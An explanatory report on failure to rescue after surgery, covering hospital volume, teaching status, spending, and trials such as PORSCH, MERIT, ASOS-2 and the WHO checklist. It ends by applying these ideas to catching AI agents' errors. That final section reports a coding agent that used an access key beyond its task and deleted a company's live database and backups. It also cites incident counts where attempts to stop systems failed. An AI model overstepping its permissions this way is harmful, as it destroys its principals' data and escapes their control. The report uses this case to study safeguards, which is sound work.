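Lee and colleagues recorded too few deaths to support their claim that 30-day mortality did not change. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.62, with a margin of error from 0.56 to 4.69, which is compatible with a large increase. The 30-day measure also misses much of the difference between the years because it excludes later deaths in hospital. In 2024, 18 patients died in hospital after a complication but only 11 patients died within 30 days, so at least seven of the 18 died later than that, compared with at least one in 2023.

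This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between hospitals, because the hospital lost its residents to a national dispute, not because of its own results. But other things changed around the same time. The clinical fellows' contracts ended in March, the valve specialist resigned in August, and consultants' typical working week rose from 60 to 80 hours. In the first few months, the hospital did 58% fewer operations, with a higher share of emergencies. The study had no comparison hospital that kept its residents, and its adjusted result is based on 32 deaths. It makes it likely that losing a whole layer of doctors harmed rescue, but it can't separate the effect of losing night cover from the effect of exhaustion among the doctors who remained.

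### Volume and teaching

Ghaferi's 2011 study found much better rescue at hospitals that often did a difficult cancer operation. However, Swiss hospitals with more surgery of all kinds did worse. A newer Swiss study, *Association between surgical volumes and postoperative outcomes after gastric cancer resection* (Klein, Warschkow and colleagues, 2026), examined only stomach cancer surgery, covering 3,861 planned operations between 2013 and 2022.

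| Stomach cancer operations at the hospital that year | Patients | Major complications | FTR | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 678 | 35.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| 6 to 9 | 706 | 38.0% | 9.7% | 3.8% |
| 10 to 15 | 833 | 42.1% | 7.7% | 3.2% |
| 16 to 21 | 872 | 42.7% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 22 to 39 | 772 | 47.2% | 3.0% | 1.4% |

The busiest hospitals had the most complications and the fewest deaths. More thorough recording of complications could explain their low failure-to-rescue rate, but not why their mortality was about half that of the next-best group.

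Klein and colleagues summarise the result as a 27% fall in the odds of failure to rescue for every ten additional operations a year. In the table, however, the whole improvement appears in the top group, and hospitals with 16 to 21 operations did no better than those with five or fewer.

That group must also be very small, because 772 patients over ten years, at 22 to 39 operations per hospital a year, amount to between two and four hospitals in an average year. These few hospitals may be good at rescue for reasons unrelated to volume. Hospitals' identification numbers changed every year in the data, so Klein and colleagues could not check whether a hospital's results improved as its volume grew. They say that no conclusion about cause can be drawn. They also cite another Swiss study, by Gerber and colleagues, in which FTR depended on the hospital's type and total number of inpatients but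 not on how many stomach cancer operations it did.

Between 2013 and 2022, FTR fell from 10.7% to 7.0% with no significant change in major complications, while the share of patients who had another operation rose from 3.6% to 8.3%. Klein and colleagues suggest that surgeons recognized complications earlier and became more willing to operate again. The share of patients who spent time in intensive care fell from 67% to 48% over the same period, so routinely sending more patients there can't explain the improvement. Having a bed for those who need one may still matter.

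Teaching hospitals have residents in the building at night, which should help. In the 2016 study by Sheetz and colleagues, teaching status changed the odds of failure to rescue by a factor of 1.08 to 1.54. *Hospital Teaching Status and Patients' Outcomes After Colon Cancer Surgery* (van Groningen, Eddes and colleagues, 2018) found a similar advantage among 23,593 Dutch patients. After adjustment for patients' illnesses and hospital volume, the odds of failure to rescue were 37% lower at teaching hospitals than at general hospitals. But the odds of a serious complication were 25% higher, and mortality was about the same.

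That combination calls for caution, because the Dutch definition of a serious complication includes any that led to another operation or a procedure by a radiologist. If doctors at teaching hospitals intervene sooner in milder cases, that lowers the FTR rate just as recording more mild complications would. The higher complication rate could also be real and offset by better rescue. Either way, a patient would have had about the same chance of surviving at either kind of hospital.

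### Spending more on treatment

Hospitals also differ in how readily they order tests, call specialists and keep patients in intensive care. The Dartmouth Atlas, an American project that maps differences in medical care, describes hospitals that do these things more readily as having an aggressive treatment style. Silber, Kaestner and colleagues (2010) compared outcomes by treatment style for 4,558,215 Medicare patients who had surgery at 3,065 hospitals. Compared with hospitals at the 25th percentile of aggressiveness, those at the 75th, a difference of $10,000 in spending, had 7% lower odds of failure to rescue, 6% lower odds of death and 1% higher odds of complications.

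One would expect this pattern if spending mainly improved the response to complications. The benefit is modest, though. At a hospital where 10% of patients with complications die, an odds ratio of 0.93 would lower that rate to about 9.4%, or about six fewer deaths per 1,000 such patients.

A 2014 study led by Sheetz found much the same among 706,520 patients at 2,544 hospitals. High-intensity hospitals had lower FTR rates but longer stays, according to Medical Xpress (2014). HealthDay reported that their FTR rates were 5% lower and that they cost more than $47,000 per inpatient, compared with about $29,500. If a fifth of surgical patients have complications and a tenth of those die, a 5% reduction would save one life per 1,000 operations. If every operation cost $17,500 more, each life saved would cost $17.5 million. This figure is not literal, because hospitals' costs differ for many reasons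 besides rescue, but it suggests that general intensity is an expensive way to improve rescue.

Both studies show only an association, and some of the patients counted as rescued may not have been saved. The intensity index in the 2014 study measures how aggressively a hospital treats Medicare patients in their last two years of life. Hospitals that score high may be slower to stop treatment when a patient is dying. Some deaths would then fall after the period the researchers counted, and the hospital would appear to have rescued patients whose deaths it had only delayed.

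### What these features leave unexplained

In 2016, Sheetz, Dimick and Ghaferi also examined how much of the difference between hospitals these features explain together. FTR rates differed up to 11-fold between hospitals with very high and very low mortality. Sorting hospitals by deaths exaggerates that range, for the same reasons as in the 2009 studies, so their analysis of the variation is more useful. Such an analysis generally estimates how much hospitals differ, then adds the known characteristics to the model and measures how much of the variation disappears.

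Patient and hospital characteristics together explained from 12% of the variation (for surgery to restore blood flow to the legs) to 57% (for removal of the oesophagus). Hospital characteristics alone probably explained less.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital one standard deviation worse than average has 1.88 times the average odds of death after a complication. Explaining 12% of the variance would reduce that ratio only to 1.81, and explaining 57% would reduce it to 1.51. Two hospitals with the same beds, nurses and teaching status could still differ a great deal in those odds.

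Sheetz and colleagues suggest that hospital culture and attitudes to safety may account for more of the difference. This would include how well nurses and surgeons work together, and whether there is a settled routine for a patient who is getting worse. The idea is reasonable, because a hospital can make surgeons easier to reach without hiring more of them. For example, a surgeon can arrange in advance for a colleague to take her calls while she operates.

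But they inferred this from the variation they couldn't explain, and did not measure culture or teamwork. That variation also includes differences in patient frailty that the records missed, and differences in surgeons' skill. Resources may account for some of it too, because a count of beds or nurses doesn't show who was free when a patient needed help.

Other evidence supports this view but is not conclusive. Van Groningen and colleagues found hospitals with significantly better rescue than the Dutch average among both general and teaching hospitals, so either type can do well. *Outcome-volume relationships and transhiatal esophagectomy* describes a programme with a mortality of only 0.5% after removal of the oesophagus, despite a moderate volume. The paper credits two senior surgeons at each operation and a deliberate focus on rescue. However, people are more likely to write up successful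 programmes, and others with the same routines may have had ordinary results. A second senior surgeon is also an extra resource, so this example doesn't separate the effect of good routines from that of having more people available. To separate them, a hospital would have to change its routines while keeping the same staff and beds.

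## Trials of earlier rescue and of prevention

In 2018 and 2019, the Dutch hospitals that operated on the pancreas changed how they monitored and treated patients after surgery, while keeping much the same staff and beds. They did so in PORSCH, a randomised trial that directly tested whether a better routine for rescue saves lives (Smits, Henry and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithm-based care versus usual care for the early recognition and management*).

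### How the PORSCH trial worked

After surgeons remove part of the pancreas, digestive juice can leak into the abdomen, a complication called a pancreatic fistula. The juice can eat through a blood vessel and cause major bleeding, and the inflammation it causes can lead to sepsis and organ failure. Of patients whose fistula is serious enough to need treatment, 12% to 18% die.

Doctors can drain the fluid through the skin or operate again. In an earlier Dutch comparison of matched patients, 36% died when surgeons operated first and 14% died when doctors drained the fluid first, according to the trial's protocol, *Care after pancreatic resection according to an algorithm for early detection* (Smits, Henry and colleagues, 2020). In that setting, 27% of patients still had another operation as their first treatment.

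PORSCH used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts with usual care and switches to the new routine at a randomly chosen time. With three invented hospitals, it would look like this:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Usual care | New routine | New routine | New routine |
| Hospital B | Usual care | Usual care | New routine | New routine |
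| Hospital C | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | New routine |

In period 2, researchers can compare Hospital A with B and C, and with its own earlier results. A before-and-after study only allows the comparison with earlier results, so it can't separate the effect of the new routine from a general improvement over the same months. The stepped-wedge design still needs a correction for the date of surgery, because patients under the new routine have surgery later on average.

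All 17 Dutch centres for pancreatic surgery took part, although one stopped doing these operations before it was due to switch to the new routine. The researchers left out 57 of the 1,805 patients, who had surgery during their hospital's four weeks of training. That left 1,748 patients, 885 with usual care and 863 with the new routine.

From the third day after surgery to the fourteenth, or until the patient went home, staff entered each patient's vital signs, blood tests and drain output into a smartphone app. Any one of these results could trigger advice to do a CT scan:

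- a temperature above 38.5°C
- C-reactive protein above 300 milligrams per litre, or above 270 from the fourth day
- C-reactive protein above 100 that had fallen by less than 10% in 24 hours

The last rule catches patients who are failing to recover even though no single result is alarming. If a patient's level fell from 180 to 170, a drop of only 6%, the app would advise a scan even if she felt well. The algorithm also used combinations of milder signs, such as a pulse above 90 with more than 20 breaths a minute. A surgeon assessed the patient every day and could order a scan without any of these signs.

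A radiologist then checked the scan against a fixed list of signs. If there was fluid that the existing drains did not reach, the app advised placing another drain through the skin, where feasible, and giving antibiotics. A patient who had not improved within 48 hours was supposed to have another scan. The app also advised when to remove drains, because leaving them in too long can cause infection.

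If staff had not filled in the app by early afternoon, someone contacted them while there was still time to scan and drain the patient that day. A panel of surgeons and radiologists was available around the clock to advise on difficult cases. The treating surgeon made the final decision. Surgeons did 75% of the scans the app recommended and followed its advice to give antibiotics 70% of the time.

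### What changed for the patients

| | Usual care | New routine |
|---|---|---|
| Fistula that needed treatment | 21% | 28% |
| Had a CT scan | 53% | 65% |
| Median day of first scan | 7 | 5 |
| Had a drain placed by a radiologist | 23% | 29% |
| Had another operation | 8% | 5% |
| Bleeding that needed a procedure | 6% | 5% |
| New organ failure | 10% | 5% |
| Died within 90 days | 5% | 3% |

The main outcome was bleeding that needed a procedure, organ failure or death. It occurred in 14% of patients under usual care and 8% under the new routine. After adjustment, the risk under the new routine was 0.48 times the risk under usual care (confidence interval 0.38 to 0.61). The risk of death alone was 0.42 times as high, but that estimate is much less precise (0.19 to 0.92) because only 67 patients died.

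The benefit looks larger with the adjustment than without it. In the raw counts, the risk of the main outcome under the new routine was about 0.60 times the risk under usual care, and the risk of death was 0.54 times. Some difference is reasonable, since 34% of patients under the new routine had severe illness before surgery, compared with 27% under usual care. The benefit is large either way, and Smits and colleagues found it in both busier and less busy hospitals.

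Based on the raw figures, there were about 23 fewer deaths and 430 more scans per 1,000 patients, or 19 extra scans for each death avoided. Average hospital costs were almost the same in both groups, probably because fewer patients needed another operation or intensive care.

### Rescue or prevention?

Smits and colleagues tested earlier rescue rather than prevention. Their routine started three days after surgery and did nothing to stop the pancreas from leaking, although they describe their aim as treating complications before they become "clinically relevant". More patients had a fistula that needed treatment under the new routine, though the increase could be due to chance. They expected an increase, because a mild leak counts as a fistula that needed treatment once the patient is given antibiotics or a drain.

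So the routine treated the first complication early and prevented secondary ones, especially organ failure. It shortened the time between the first abnormal reading and treatment, which counts as rescue, though at an earlier stage than many people picture.

There is no sign that the routine helped patients whose organs had already failed. Under usual care, 44 patients died and 92 had organ failure, or 48 deaths for every 100 patients with organ failure. Under the new routine, 23 died and 39 had organ failure, or 59 deaths for every 100. Some of those who died may not have had organ failure, so these ratios are not proper failure-to-rescue rates. But they suggest that the gain came from preventing organ failure.

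The published failure-to-rescue rate fell from 15% (44 of 290 patients with major complications) to 8% (23 of 301). The extra mild cases explain almost none of that fall, because the new rate would still have been about 8% if the share of patients with a major complication had stayed the same.

It is harder to say which part of the routine worked, because Smits and colleagues did not test the parts separately. Patients had earlier scans, more drains, fewer repeat operations, a daily assessment by a pancreatic surgeon and access to an expert panel. Choosing drains over surgery may have helped even without earlier detection. The share of patients who had another operation fell by three percentage points. If all the patients who avoided another operation had a drain instead, and the earlier difference of 36% against 14% is the true effect of that choice, the switch to drains would account for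 about 0.7 of the 2.3 points by which mortality fell. Most of the benefit would still need another explanation, the obvious one being that leaks were found two days sooner.

*Reducing Complications in Pancreaticoduodenectomy*, a 2026 review, calls PORSCH the most compelling evidence for this kind of care. That seems right for a single operation in a single country. The patients and their doctors knew which routine was in use, but the committee that judged the outcomes did not, and deciding whether a patient died takes little judgement.

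### Survival years later

*Long-term oncological outcomes following algorithm-based care versus usual care* (Schouten, Prinsze and colleagues, 2026) followed the 1,090 PORSCH patients who had cancer of the pancreas or nearby organs. After adjustment for the patients' health and tumours, the hazard ratio for death was 0.76 (margin of error 0.62 to 0.93), which means that at any given time patients under the new routine were dying at about three-quarters the rate of those under usual care. Over the first three years, patients under the new routine lived 2.1 months longer on average.

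This result is much less secure than the original one. The researchers planned the analysis after the trial. Without the adjustment for health and tumours, the ratio was 0.85 (margin of error 0.71 to 1.02), which chance could explain.

Fewer early deaths can't account for the whole gain either. Suppose the new routine saved between two and three of every 100 patients, and each lived another 24 months within the three-year period. The average for the whole group would rise by about 0.6 months, less than a third of the reported gain. More chemotherapy doesn't seem to explain the rest. Severe complications often leave patients too weak for it, but among patients with the main type of pancreatic cancer who survived their hospital stay, 52% had chemotherapy after surgery under the new routine and 58% under usual care.

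A second trial may also have affected survival. PACAP-1 introduced best practices for pancreatic cancer care at the same Dutch centres at nearly the same time. According to its protocol, *Impact of nationwide enhanced implementation of best practices in pancreatic cancer care*, hospitals switched in the same random order as in PORSCH, so a hospital that adopted the PORSCH routine early would also have adopted the PACAP-1 practices early. Correcting for the date of surgery doesn't fully separate the effects of the two trials. The fall in deaths within 90 days is better evidence about rescue than the survival figures.

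### An emergency team that staff seldom called

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005) reports the MERIT trial, which tested a more general approach in 23 Australian hospitals. Twelve hospitals set up a medical emergency team, a form of rapid response team, and eleven continued as before. Staff could call the team if a patient's vital signs crossed set limits or if they were seriously worried about the patient. The trial covered hospital patients in general, not only surgical patients.

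The new teams received 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 for the existing emergency teams at the other hospitals. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 in hospitals with the new teams and 5.86 in those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.640).

Among patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care unexpectedly, staff had called the team for only 30%. Even if the team prevented half of these events when called, reaching 30% of patients would prevent just 15% of events. The observed difference was about 9%, so MERIT doesn't show that such teams are useless once they arrive. The 30% may be slightly too low, because it leaves out patients whom the team treated successfully on the ward and who therefore never needed intensive care.

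Hillman and colleagues considered several explanations, including poor implementation, too small a trial, and improvement at the control hospitals because they knew they were in a study. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell in the two groups combined. Each explanation is plausible, but only the low rate of calls is supported by a figure, and it fits the reluctance and misjudgement that researchers have observed on wards.

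### Closer observation in African hospitals

Jaraczewski and colleagues report that an earlier survey found African surgical patients were twice as likely to die as patients elsewhere, although they were younger and at lower risk. Most of the deaths occurred on ordinary wards, which suggested that closer observation might save lives. *Enhanced postoperative surveillance versus standard of care to reduce mortality* (Biccard, du Toit and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of this idea, ASOS-2, with 28,892 patients at 332 hospitals in 28 countries.

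Hospitals in the intervention group scored each patient's risk from factors such as age and the urgency of the operation. Staff were to give the riskiest fifth of patients as many of five measures as possible: a ward with a higher level of care, more frequent checks by nurses, a bed visible from the nurses' station, a family member at the bedside, and a bedside guide to common complications and their treatment. Each hospital decided how long to continue these measures.

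Mortality was 1.3% in both groups. The adjusted margin of error ran from 31% fewer deaths to 33% more, so the mortality result alone doesn't rule out the 25% reduction the researchers had hoped for. They had planned to include 64,200 patients, but many hospitals never started and the pandemic stopped recruitment early.

The results for high-risk patients are more informative, because only they received the extra measures. Among them, 5.9% died with closer observation and 5.4% without it. The published uncertainty range runs from 12% fewer deaths to 39% more, which would rule out a 25% reduction. However, the range is about as narrow as it would be if patients at the same hospital were no more alike than patients at different hospitals, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

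The staff were good at identifying patients in danger. Mortality was 5.6% among patients with high scores, compared with 0.2% among the rest. Staff also provided at least one of the measures to more than 95% of high-risk patients in the first two days. But only 40% of the hospitals reliably provided the bedside guide together with another measure, and results were no better at hospitals that delivered the package more fully.

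Biccard and colleagues offer several explanations. Wards typically had one nurse for eight patients by day and one for twelve at night, and many teams found the extra checks and paperwork a burden. Some clinicians did not trust the risk score, and hospital teams did not think the guide made much difference. The researchers could not tell whether closer observation led to more treatment, or whether hospitals had the means to treat what their staff found.

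In *Family supplemented patient monitoring after surgery (SMARTER)*, a pilot trial in Uganda, researchers trained patients' relatives to measure vital signs every four hours. The median number of complete sets of readings in the first three days rose from zero to three. There were 6 deaths among 718 patients before the change and 12 among 677 after it. These are far too few deaths to show whether the training helped or harmed patients, but they don't support the idea that more readings are enough to prevent deaths.

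### Continuous monitoring

Wearable monitors can take readings all day without adding to nurses' work. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O’Connell and colleagues, 2026) tested them on two wards of an American hospital. All patients wore a wrist monitor, but staff on only one ward at a time could see the readings and receive the usual alerts. The wards swapped roles about every four weeks for a year. An alert went to the patient's nurse, then to other nurses if nobody responded, and then to the unit manager.

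The analysis covered 798 higher-risk patients. Over 48 hours, those with visible monitoring spent a median of 71 minutes with low blood oxygen, compared with 104 minutes for the others. Periods of low blood pressure and fast pulse did not fall significantly. Four patients died and 21 went to intensive care with visible monitoring, compared with seven and 31 without it, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

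The researchers had planned to count nurses' responses to alerts, but the wards did not document them well enough. About the same share of patients in each group received extra oxygen. Khanna and colleagues suggest that nurses who saw the alerts took small, unrecorded steps more often, such as changing a patient's position or encouraging deep breaths. They also suspect that alarms were so frequent that staff ignored some of them. The trial shows that nurses corrected one abnormal reading sooner, but not whether this prevents deaths.

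A Danish trial of 400 patients, published in 2025, had a similar result. Khanna and colleagues report that the intervention reduced the time patients spent with low oxygen by an average of 47 minutes a day. Rigshospitalet, the Copenhagen hospital that ran the trial, had chosen total time with severely abnormal vital signs as the main measure, so this trial too focused on vital signs more than survival.

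*Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, new disability three months after surgery. It occurred in 39.1% of patients with continuous monitoring and 43.7% of those without. The pandemic ended the trial early, and all 230 monitored patients came from one hospital, so the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

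Vital signs are also limited in what they can reveal. The protocol for another trial, *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, cites a finding that 59.4% of patients have at least one abnormal vital sign in the four hours before their heart or breathing stops. A monitor might find nothing abnormal in many of the others during that time.

### The surgical checklist

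The best-known attempt to prevent surgical complications is the World Health Organization's checklist. The surgical team goes through its 19 items in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Among other things, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks that the patient has had antibiotics if needed, and counts the instruments and sponges.

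Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). Complications fell from 11.0% of the 3,733 patients studied before the hospitals introduced the checklist to 7.0% of the 3,955 studied afterwards, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

If every death followed a complication, the failure-to-rescue rate fell from 13.6% to 11.4%. Taken at face value, the study's results imply that about 70% of the fall in deaths, divided as before, came from preventing complications and 30% from better rescue. Some improvement in rescue is plausible, because the checklist also prompts the team to prepare for heavy blood loss and to discuss concerns about the patient's recovery.

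The weakness is the before-and-after design, with no hospital that continued without the checklist. The staff also knew that researchers were watching them.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Adjusted mortality went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was significant. The confidence interval for the odds ratio of death, 0.80 to 1.03, is consistent with a modest benefit but not with one close to the halving seen in 2009.

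*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial of the checklist at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the fall in deaths could be due to chance. The trial is stronger evidence that a checklist can prevent complications than the 2009 study was. The Ontario hospitals reported using their checklists almost every time, but a team can tick every box without checking anything, which may be why the province-wide requirement achieved so little.

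### What each trial settled in advance

The trials differ in how much they left for staff to work out once a patient was in trouble.

| | Trigger | Action | Person responsible | Means to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORSCH | Daily limits for blood tests and vital signs | Scan, then a drain or antibiotics | The treating surgeon, with reminders to staff | Radiologists at the hospital and an expert panel |
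| MERIT | Limits for vital signs, or serious worry | Call the team, which chooses the treatment | Whoever notices the problem | A trained team on call |
| ASOS-2 | A high risk score | Closer observation, with a guide to treatment | Left to each hospital | Existing staff and beds |
| Khanna and colleagues | Alarms for oxygen, pulse and blood pressure | Left to the nurses | The patient's nurse, then others in turn | The ward's usual resources |
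| WHO checklist | Three set points in every operation | Named checks | The theatre team, led by one person | Mostly equipment already in the theatre |

PORSCH settled all four and is the only one of the rescue trials that clearly reduced deaths. In MERIT, the trigger and the team were in place, but a member of staff still had to decide to call. ASOS-2 identified the right patients but left the response to wards that could barely carry out the observation. The monitoring trial sent the alert to a named nurse but did not specify what she should do.

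Patients' risk does not explain why PORSCH succeeded and ASOS-2 failed, because the high-risk patients in ASOS-2 died about as often under usual care (5.4%) as the PORSCH patients did (5.0%). But the right action was much easier to specify in PORSCH because the likely problem was known. The trial covered one type of operation and mainly one dangerous complication, which doctors can see on a scan and often treat with a drain. The ASOS-2 guide had to cover infections, pneumonia, kidney injury, bleeding and cardiac arrest after every kind of surgery.

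The table therefore suggests why some of these trials failed but doesn't prove it. The Ontario checklist also specified the trigger, the action and the people responsible, but it had little measurable effect. A trial of the same PORSCH thresholds with and without the reminders, or with and without the expert panel, would help show which of these arrangements matter.

The checklist has one practical advantage over the interventions tested in every rescue trial in the table. Teams use it at a point that occurs in every operation, so nobody has to recognize that a patient is getting worse before the team acts.

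## When catching an AI agent's errors reduces harm more than preventing them

Like a hospital, a company that uses an AI agent to pay invoices or edit code can try to reduce errors or to catch more of them before they do damage. A simple model, built for this report with invented figures, compares the two options.

H = e × (1 − d × s × r)

H is the chance that a task ends in harm, and e is the chance that the agent makes an error. A rescue has three steps: d is the chance that someone notices the error in time, s is the chance that they escalate it once they have noticed, and r is the chance that the response then works. In surgical terms, e is the complication rate and the part in brackets is the failure-to-rescue rate.

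Suppose e is 10%, d is 0.6, s is 0.7 and r is 0.8. All three steps succeed for 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 33.6% of errors, and the other 66.4% do harm.

| Change | Error rate | Errors rescued | Harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 33.6% | 6.6% |
| Half as many errors | 5% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| Noticing (d) raised to 0.9 | 10% | 50.4% | 5.0% |
| Noticing made perfect | 10% | 56.0% | 4.4% |
| All three steps raised to 0.9 | 10% | 72.9% | 2.7% |

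Noticing every error still helps less than halving the number of errors, because many of the problems that people notice go unreported or unrepaired. Real agents also often fail to recover from errors they notice. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents completed the task in 15.6% of runs when they recognised an earlier error and in 12.2% when they did not.

Harm is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that nobody rescues, so halving either one halves the harm. Which to work on depends on how hard each is to reduce and how much room for improvement is left. Halving the share of unrescued errors would take a success rate of about 87% at each of the three steps. That may be easy if the company has never told anyone whom to call, but hard if it has already fixed the obvious gaps.

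Which improvement reduces harm more also depends on how many errors are already rescued. With the original figures, 10% fewer errors would cut harm by 0.66 percentage points, while making any one step of the rescue 10% more reliable would cut it by only 0.34. Improving a rescue step becomes the better choice once more than half of errors are rescued. If each of the three steps works 90% of the time, making one of them 10% more reliable would cut harm by 0.73 points, compared with 0.27 for 10% fewer errors.

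The model overstates the benefit of prevention because it treats all errors as equally easy to catch. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and have a 0.9 chance of being caught, while the other half are hidden and have a 0.3 chance. The average is still 0.6. If better training removes all the obvious errors and none of the hidden ones, the error rate halves, but harm falls only to 4.2%, because people would have caught most of the obvious errors anyway. Similarly, a hospital that prevents mostly mild complications reduces deaths by a smaller proportion than it reduces complications.

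### Earlier versions of the argument

Computer scientists made a similar case about internet servers 25 years ago. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, started from the premise that hardware, software and people will inevitably fail, and argued for more emphasis on repair. A year later, David Patterson and colleagues set out the approach in *Recovery Oriented Computing*, which treats faults and operator errors as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved". They measured success by availability, the share of time that a system works:

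Availability = time to failure ÷ (time to failure + time to repair)

A server that runs for an average of 1,000 hours between failures and takes an average of 10 hours to repair is available 99.0% of the time. Either doubling the time between failures or halving the repair time raises that to 99.5%. As in the harm model, equal proportional improvements have the same effect.

In *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), Fox, one of the project's leaders, still argued for faster repair, partly because it is easier to measure. Manufacturers claimed that their disks ran for 120 years between failures, and checking such a claim takes many years of operation across many machines, whereas anyone can time a repair that lasts a few hours. With AI agents, rescue is likewise easier to measure than a low error rate. A company would need about 30,000 tasks without an error to be reasonably confident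 that its agent errs less than once in 10,000. It could estimate its rescue rate to within about ten percentage points by planting 100 errors and counting how many its staff catch and repair, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

Fox also observed that outages with the same total length can do different amounts of harm. In April 2002, eBay was down for 280 minutes. One six-minute outage a week would have added up to about the same downtime over a year, but few people would have noticed.

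The precedent has limits. Fox called the successes at internet companies "currently anecdotal". Two years later, Candea, Brown and colleagues (2004) warned in *Recovery-oriented computing* that recovery can fail too, and recommended several lines of defence. More importantly for agents, availability measures only whether a system is running, so a server that stays up all year but pays the wrong suppliers still has 100% availability.

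Few writers have compared AI agents with medical rescue. In *How Emergency Medicine Solves the Alignment Problem* (2023), the pseudonymous StrivingForLegibility compares an AI system to an ambulance technician, who may perform only certain treatments in certain situations on behalf of a medical director. The comparison mostly concerns limiting what an agent may do. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review failures of clinical AI as surgeons review deaths and complications. It notes that software changes between versions and that a failure can be hard to reproduce. Because such reviews happen after the harm, they can improve only later rescues. In *Whoever Holds the Context Writes the Note*, a commentary on one design for AI agents, Fullington remarks that the design resembles three decades of hospital safety work under other names.

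Unlike Silber's work on hospitals, none of these three separates how often agents err from how often someone corrects the error. The nearest parallel is *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a software engineering study that doesn't mention medicine. It examined coding agents built on 2025 models such as GPT-5 and found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error.

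### When the surgical reasoning applies to agents

Even within hospitals, PSNet cautions that what improves rescue after surgery may not work in the same way for other patients. An agent is much further from a surgical ward, so the reasoning needs conditions. Investing in rescue makes sense for an agent when:

- nobody can prevent all the errors
- time passes between the error and the harm
- someone can undo the harm
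- whoever checks the work does not share the cause of the error
- someone able to act is within reach.

Public records contain cases where these conditions did not hold. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 reported incidents by what went wrong between people and AI systems in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. Four of their categories concern what happened after an error. The right-hand column of the table covers systems that led the task while people only delegated, approved or watched.

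| What failed after the error | All incidents | More autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed before the error affected later steps or other people | 152 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over control failed | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody could repair the harm | 42 | 20 |

An incident can appear in more than one row. Among the more autonomous systems, lack of time was a more common problem than failure to notice the error. But errors that nobody notices don't reach a public database, so the count in the first row is surely too low. Wang and colleagues also warn that their counts don't estimate how often each failure happens in use.

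**Errors that nobody can fully prevent.** Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong. If each step independently has a 1 in 200 chance of an error, the agent will make at least one error in about 10% of 20-step tasks and 63% of 200-step tasks. Some errors are easy to rule out, though. An agent that only needs to read a calendar should not have permission to delete appointments, and removing that permission is better than any amount of monitoring.

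Catching an error reduces harm only if there is time to act. The man with the bowel leak had sixteen hours between the first sign and his second operation, but the company PocketOS had about nine seconds to stop a coding agent from erasing its live database and the backups stored with it. Wang and colleagues describe how the agent, while doing a routine job, found and used an access key that was meant for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete data. No person could have noticed and responded in time, but a key with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion.

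A principal can sometimes create time to catch an error by delaying the effects of an agent's actions. For example, a program can hold each outgoing email for an hour, or keep a code change away from customers until a colleague has read it. The delay helps only if somebody checks the work during it. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, half of the failed runs were past the point of recovery by about step 12, but it took until about step 16 for half to show a visible sign of trouble.

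**Harm that someone can undo.** *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions that must hold before anyone can restore an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state exists, whoever is acting can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A wrong edit to a private file under version control, which keeps every earlier version, usually meets all three. A payment to the wrong account fails the second, because the bank or the recipient has to return the money. Customer data sent to a stranger fails the third, even if there is a backup.

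The next table uses the harm model to show how much this matters. In it, r is 0.95 for the file and 0.1 for the data, and the other starting values are the same as before.

| | Wrong edit, r = 0.95 | Disclosed data, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at the start | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Half as many errors | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Noticing and escalation both raised to 0.9 | 2.3% | 9.2% |

Better noticing and escalation reduce harm more than halving the errors does in the case of the file, but they do almost nothing for the data, where the only sensible approach is prevention. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, that actions which are harder to repair justify more evidence and independent review before the agent takes them. It adds that undoing an action has to include undoing its consequences, since restoring a file on one computer does not recall software the company has already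 released.

Many agents can take such actions. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, and put 115 of them (21.5%) in the least reversible of five classes. Of the 203 tools they classified as doing more than reading, 57% were in that class. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148, he rated 67 as less reversible than in the draft and six as more reversible. The true share may therefore be larger, though the review also relied heavily on AI suggestions.

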